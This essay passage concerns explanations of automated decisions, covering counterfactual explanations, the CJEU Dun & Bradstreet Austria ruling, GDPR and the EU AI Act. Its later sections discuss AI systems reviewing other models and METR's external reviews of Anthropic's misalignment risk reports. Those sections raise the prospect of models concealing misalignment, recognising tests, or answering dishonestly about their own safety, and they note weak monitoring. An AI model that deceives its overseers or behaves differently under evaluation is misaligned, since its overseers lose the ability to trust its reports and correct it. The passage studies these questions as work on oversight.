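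Interpretability can help with the first and last of these. Whether the city may count a fact depends on housing law and the city's own policy, so measuring activations can't settle it. But a lawyer can't judge whether the city was allowed to use a fact until somebody finds out that the model used it.

### The case for a right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a moral right to explanations of this kind. Her argument starts from an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, roughly a person's ability to represent their own interests to the institutions that have power over them. This matters most in institutions that people can't easily avoid. The applicant can't switch to another benefits office the way a shopper can switch shops.

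To look after themselves in an institution, people have to know its rules beforehand so that they can plan, and be able to tell afterwards whether officials applied them properly. They can do neither if the rules are hidden in a model's weights. Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe people an explanation of how their rules led to a decision and what is supposed to justify those rules. She accepts that this has drawbacks but thinks they are tolerable.

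Elanor Taylor objected in 2023 that explanations good enough to serve these purposes may be difficult or even impossible to extract from automated systems. She would instead judge such systems by their outcomes, much as Krishnan suggested. Looking at outcomes might reveal a pattern across districts that no applicant could have found in his own letter.

That works well for finding unfair patterns but not individual mistakes. If the model misread one date on one form, the approval rates would look the same. That applicant would still need an explanation of his own case, however fair the model was on average. Taylor's doubt about whether anyone can supply one is harder to answer, and the answer depends partly on how well interpretability works.

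### Explaining a decision without opening the model

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to a person's data that would have changed the decision. These explanations don't require access to a model's internals. In one of their examples, a bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000 and would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000.

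To find such a change, a program searches for altered data x′ that make the following total as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term is small when the altered data produce the wanted output, and the second is small when the altered data stay close to the real data. λ sets the weight of the first term, and the program raises it until the output is close enough to y′.

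Closeness is awkward to measure because the data come in different units. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that quantity typically varies among people. Suppose incomes typically differ from the median by £10,000 and time at an address by two years. Raising an income by £15,000 then counts as 1.5, and adding four years at an address counts as 2. If either change would secure the loan, the program reports the change in income because it is the smaller of the two.

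Usually several changes would reverse a decision, and somebody has to choose which to report. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that this choice gives the decision-maker a good deal of power over the person receiving the explanation. They also noted that a change that looks small in the data may be very hard to make in real life.

If the benefits office's model penalises a missing payslip in only one district, the applicant would have been approved had he sent his payslip or lived in another district. The city could choose to tell him only about the payslip. That explanation would be true, and it might help him get housing support next month. But he would never learn that the model does not penalise missing payslips in other districts, which is what he has most reason to contest.

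The city could avoid this by reporting every change that would have reversed the decision. That is easy for a formula with two variables, but a real application contains hundreds of facts, and a language model may also respond to how the applicant words them. Interpretability could help here. If the developer found a feature that represented the district, she would know to try changing the address, which she might not otherwise have thought of.

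### The refused phone contract

European law already requires some explanations of automated decisions. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which people have a right to under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

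Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. But the assessment the phone company received had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. Someone who believed Dun & Bradstreet's account might have formed a coherent picture of how it rated her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports that Grimm calls this "subjective understanding", a grasp of how claims fit together that doesn't depend on their being true. Such understanding would have been useless to CK, because she would have been arguing against a calculation that had not produced the refusal.

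An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the firm should give CK its formula, the data about her that it had used, and the value it had assigned her for each factor. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check its account.

The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, mainly so that she could give her view of the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The firm could not excuse itself by saying that its calculations were complicated. However, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result.

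This last suggestion closely resembles Wachter and colleagues' proposal. But the Court also held that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used, so a letter that mentioned the payslip but not the district would probably not meet that requirement.

The benefits applicant may also fall outside the GDPR's rule, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing, because a caseworker signs the decision on his application. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the rule may still cover the applicant if the caseworker signs whatever the model recommends, but it might not if the caseworker reconsiders each application.

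### Article 86 and the circuit diagram

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids this difficulty because it covers decisions an organisation bases on an AI system's output, even if a person has the final say. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

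It is less clear when people can rely on the right in Article 86. An amendment in 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 86 is in a separate, later chapter on remedies, so the delay does not clearly apply to it. But the rules that define high-risk systems are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A city could argue that the right has nothing to apply to until that chapter takes effect, and the applicant could reply that lawmakers would have named Article 86 in the amendment if they had meant to postpone it.

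A circuit diagram would almost certainly fail the test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because it describes the model's steps and most applicants couldn't follow it. It would do no better under Article 86, because it can't show what part the model's recommendation played in the office, such as whether caseworkers ever depart from it. The main elements of the decision are also facts the applicant would recognise, such as a missing payslip, rather than features and attention heads.

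The research behind the diagram could still be valuable, because the GDPR requires an account of the procedure the system "actually applied", and a plausible story written afterwards doesn't meet that requirement. A developer who has tested a circuit has better grounds for saying that the district affected the decision. The applicant would then be told this in a plain sentence, and somebody else would have to check the evidence for it.

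### Relying on somebody else

The CJEU expects courts to do this kind of checking. A firm that considers part of an explanation a trade secret must show that part to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally refused access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. CK may therefore have to rely on a judge's assessment of evidence she cannot see herself.

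The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that relying on others in this way is often rational and usually unavoidable. His main example was a physics paper about the lifetime of certain particles. Its 99 authors had different specialities, and none of them could have produced or fully justified the result alone. Hardwig thought we must either accept that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or say that the group knows it and no individual does.

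Hardwig was writing about knowledge, and understanding is harder to pass on by telling people things. But CK doesn't need to understand everything the judge examined. If the judge confirms that the firm's explanation is accurate, CK can rely on that while she works out for herself what is wrong with the decision. Other people can check the evidence for her more easily than they can supply the facts about her life that might defeat the decision.

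The city as a whole may also understand something that no one who works there does. In a 2021 paper on group understanding, Kenneth Boyd found problems both with the view that a group understands something only if most or all of its members do, and with the view that its understanding doesn't depend solely on theirs.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins gave a good example for the second view in 1995, when he described how a team navigated a large navy ship near land. Some sailors measured the directions of landmarks, another recorded the measurements, and another drew them as lines on a chart to find the ship's position. The sailors taking the measurements couldn't see the chart, and the one at the chart couldn't see the landmarks. Together they could work out where the ship would go if it turned. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's test requires only correct answers to what-if questions, so by that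 test the team understood something that its individual members did not.

In the city, each person knows a different part of the case. The developer knows that the model penalises a missing payslip in one district, the caseworker knows the applicant's circumstances, and the city's lawyer knows that the decision may not depend on the district. If they talk to one another, the office can give the applicant a proper answer, but if each of them only files a report, it can't, even though it has all the information it needs. An outsider could test this by sending the office a new question and checking whether the answer is right.

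Contesting a decision tests a group harder than navigating does, because people bring reasons that nobody planned for. Suppose the applicant writes that his employer went bankrupt and nobody is left to issue a payslip. An office that passes each letter from desk to desk might reply that he must send the payslip. Somebody has to see that the city wanted the payslip as proof of income, which a bank statement would also provide. So at least one person who can change the decision needs to understand how the rule applies to the applicant's case, even if colleagues or experts supply everything else.

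### AI as interpreter

Some of those experts may be AI systems. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons and search models for hidden objectives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on the dangers of the company's own models, includes Claude's review of one of its risk assessments.

If understanding is the ability to answer what-if questions, there is no obvious reason an AI system couldn't understand another model better than any person does. But that would help human overseers only if they had good reason to believe what the system told them. Hardwig wrote in 1991 that people who depend on experts must trust the experts' honesty as well as their competence. A developer who asks Claude whether Claude is safe can't assume it is honest, because its honesty is part of what she wants to find out. She could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by using another company's model and testing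 it first on models with planted faults.

People often rely on others to understand things for them. A client may win a case without understanding the statute that decided it, because her lawyer understood it. But the lawyer works for the client, who can dismiss her, and the lawyer can lose her licence for misleading a court. An AI system that the city runs to explain the city's decisions is in a very different position from one that works for the applicant.

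It is also safer to use an AI interpreter to supply reasons than to judge decisions. Suppose the interpreter tells the applicant that the model approved people from other districts who had left out their payslips. He can raise this with the city, which can check it by rerunning his application with a different address. Neither side has to trust the interpreter or understand how it found the pattern. If it had said only that the decision was unfair, he would have had no specific claim for the city to answer.

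### What METR could see

The public has to rely on people with access to a company to judge whether its most advanced models might cause a catastrophe, because nobody can settle that question by rerunning one application. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, has become one of the main groups making these judgments.

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* on the models it had by mid-July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic supports this estimate by arguing that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also expects its safeguards to prevent much of the harm from milder or narrower misalignment.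 But it admits that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material Anthropic had withheld from the public. For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had supplied other material besides its drafts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the 2026 review but did neither.

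The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Their reason for agreeing requires little understanding of the models. Someone who knows nothing about a toddler's character can still be confident that the toddler won't rob a bank. But this reassurance lasts only while the models' abilities stay limited. After that, the company will need evidence about what the models are disposed to do.

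Some examples in the withheld material also led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could therefore have believed only true statements and still overestimated the monitoring.

METR had once before agreed with a conclusion while rejecting the case for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. The claim relied partly on a survey of how the model was being used, in which Anthropic had miscounted one missing answer as a "no". METR considered the evidence in the report inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. Anyone who read only the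 two conclusions would have missed this dispute about the evidence.

### More access, and less to show for it

On 15 October, five days before METR published its review of the misalignment argument, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team much greater access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this information and report their conclusions, and aims to close the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

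According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators also need the right expertise and tests that others can repeat, which may require access to a model's weights.

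In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had seen a large amount of private data, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

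In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

The redactions matter more because, as METR acknowledges, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about what the evidence meant, as well as its honesty in reporting it, and they can't compare that judgement with their own.

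Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outside scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but she thinks they should see enough evidence to form their own view of difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would also let them judge the evaluators, since a verdict alone doesn't show whether the investigation behind it was any good.

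The example of Hardwig's physicists doesn't answer Cotra. Each of them had to trust the others, but they published their results for physicists outside the team to criticise, and another laboratory could try to repeat the experiment. Most people could never have checked the paper, but they didn't need to, because outside experts could. With the most informative evidence redacted, outside experts can check little more than anyone else can.

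Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a different objection, that METR is too close to Anthropic and too weak to restrain it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

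Better access wouldn't resolve this objection, and might even bring the two organisations closer. METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic concludes. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR can give reasons against a risk assessment, as it did in May and October, but can't make Anthropic answer them. That puts it in a weaker position than CK, who could take Dun & Bradstreet to court. Governments could change this. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments might support the funding, access and independence of evaluators who work inside AI companies.
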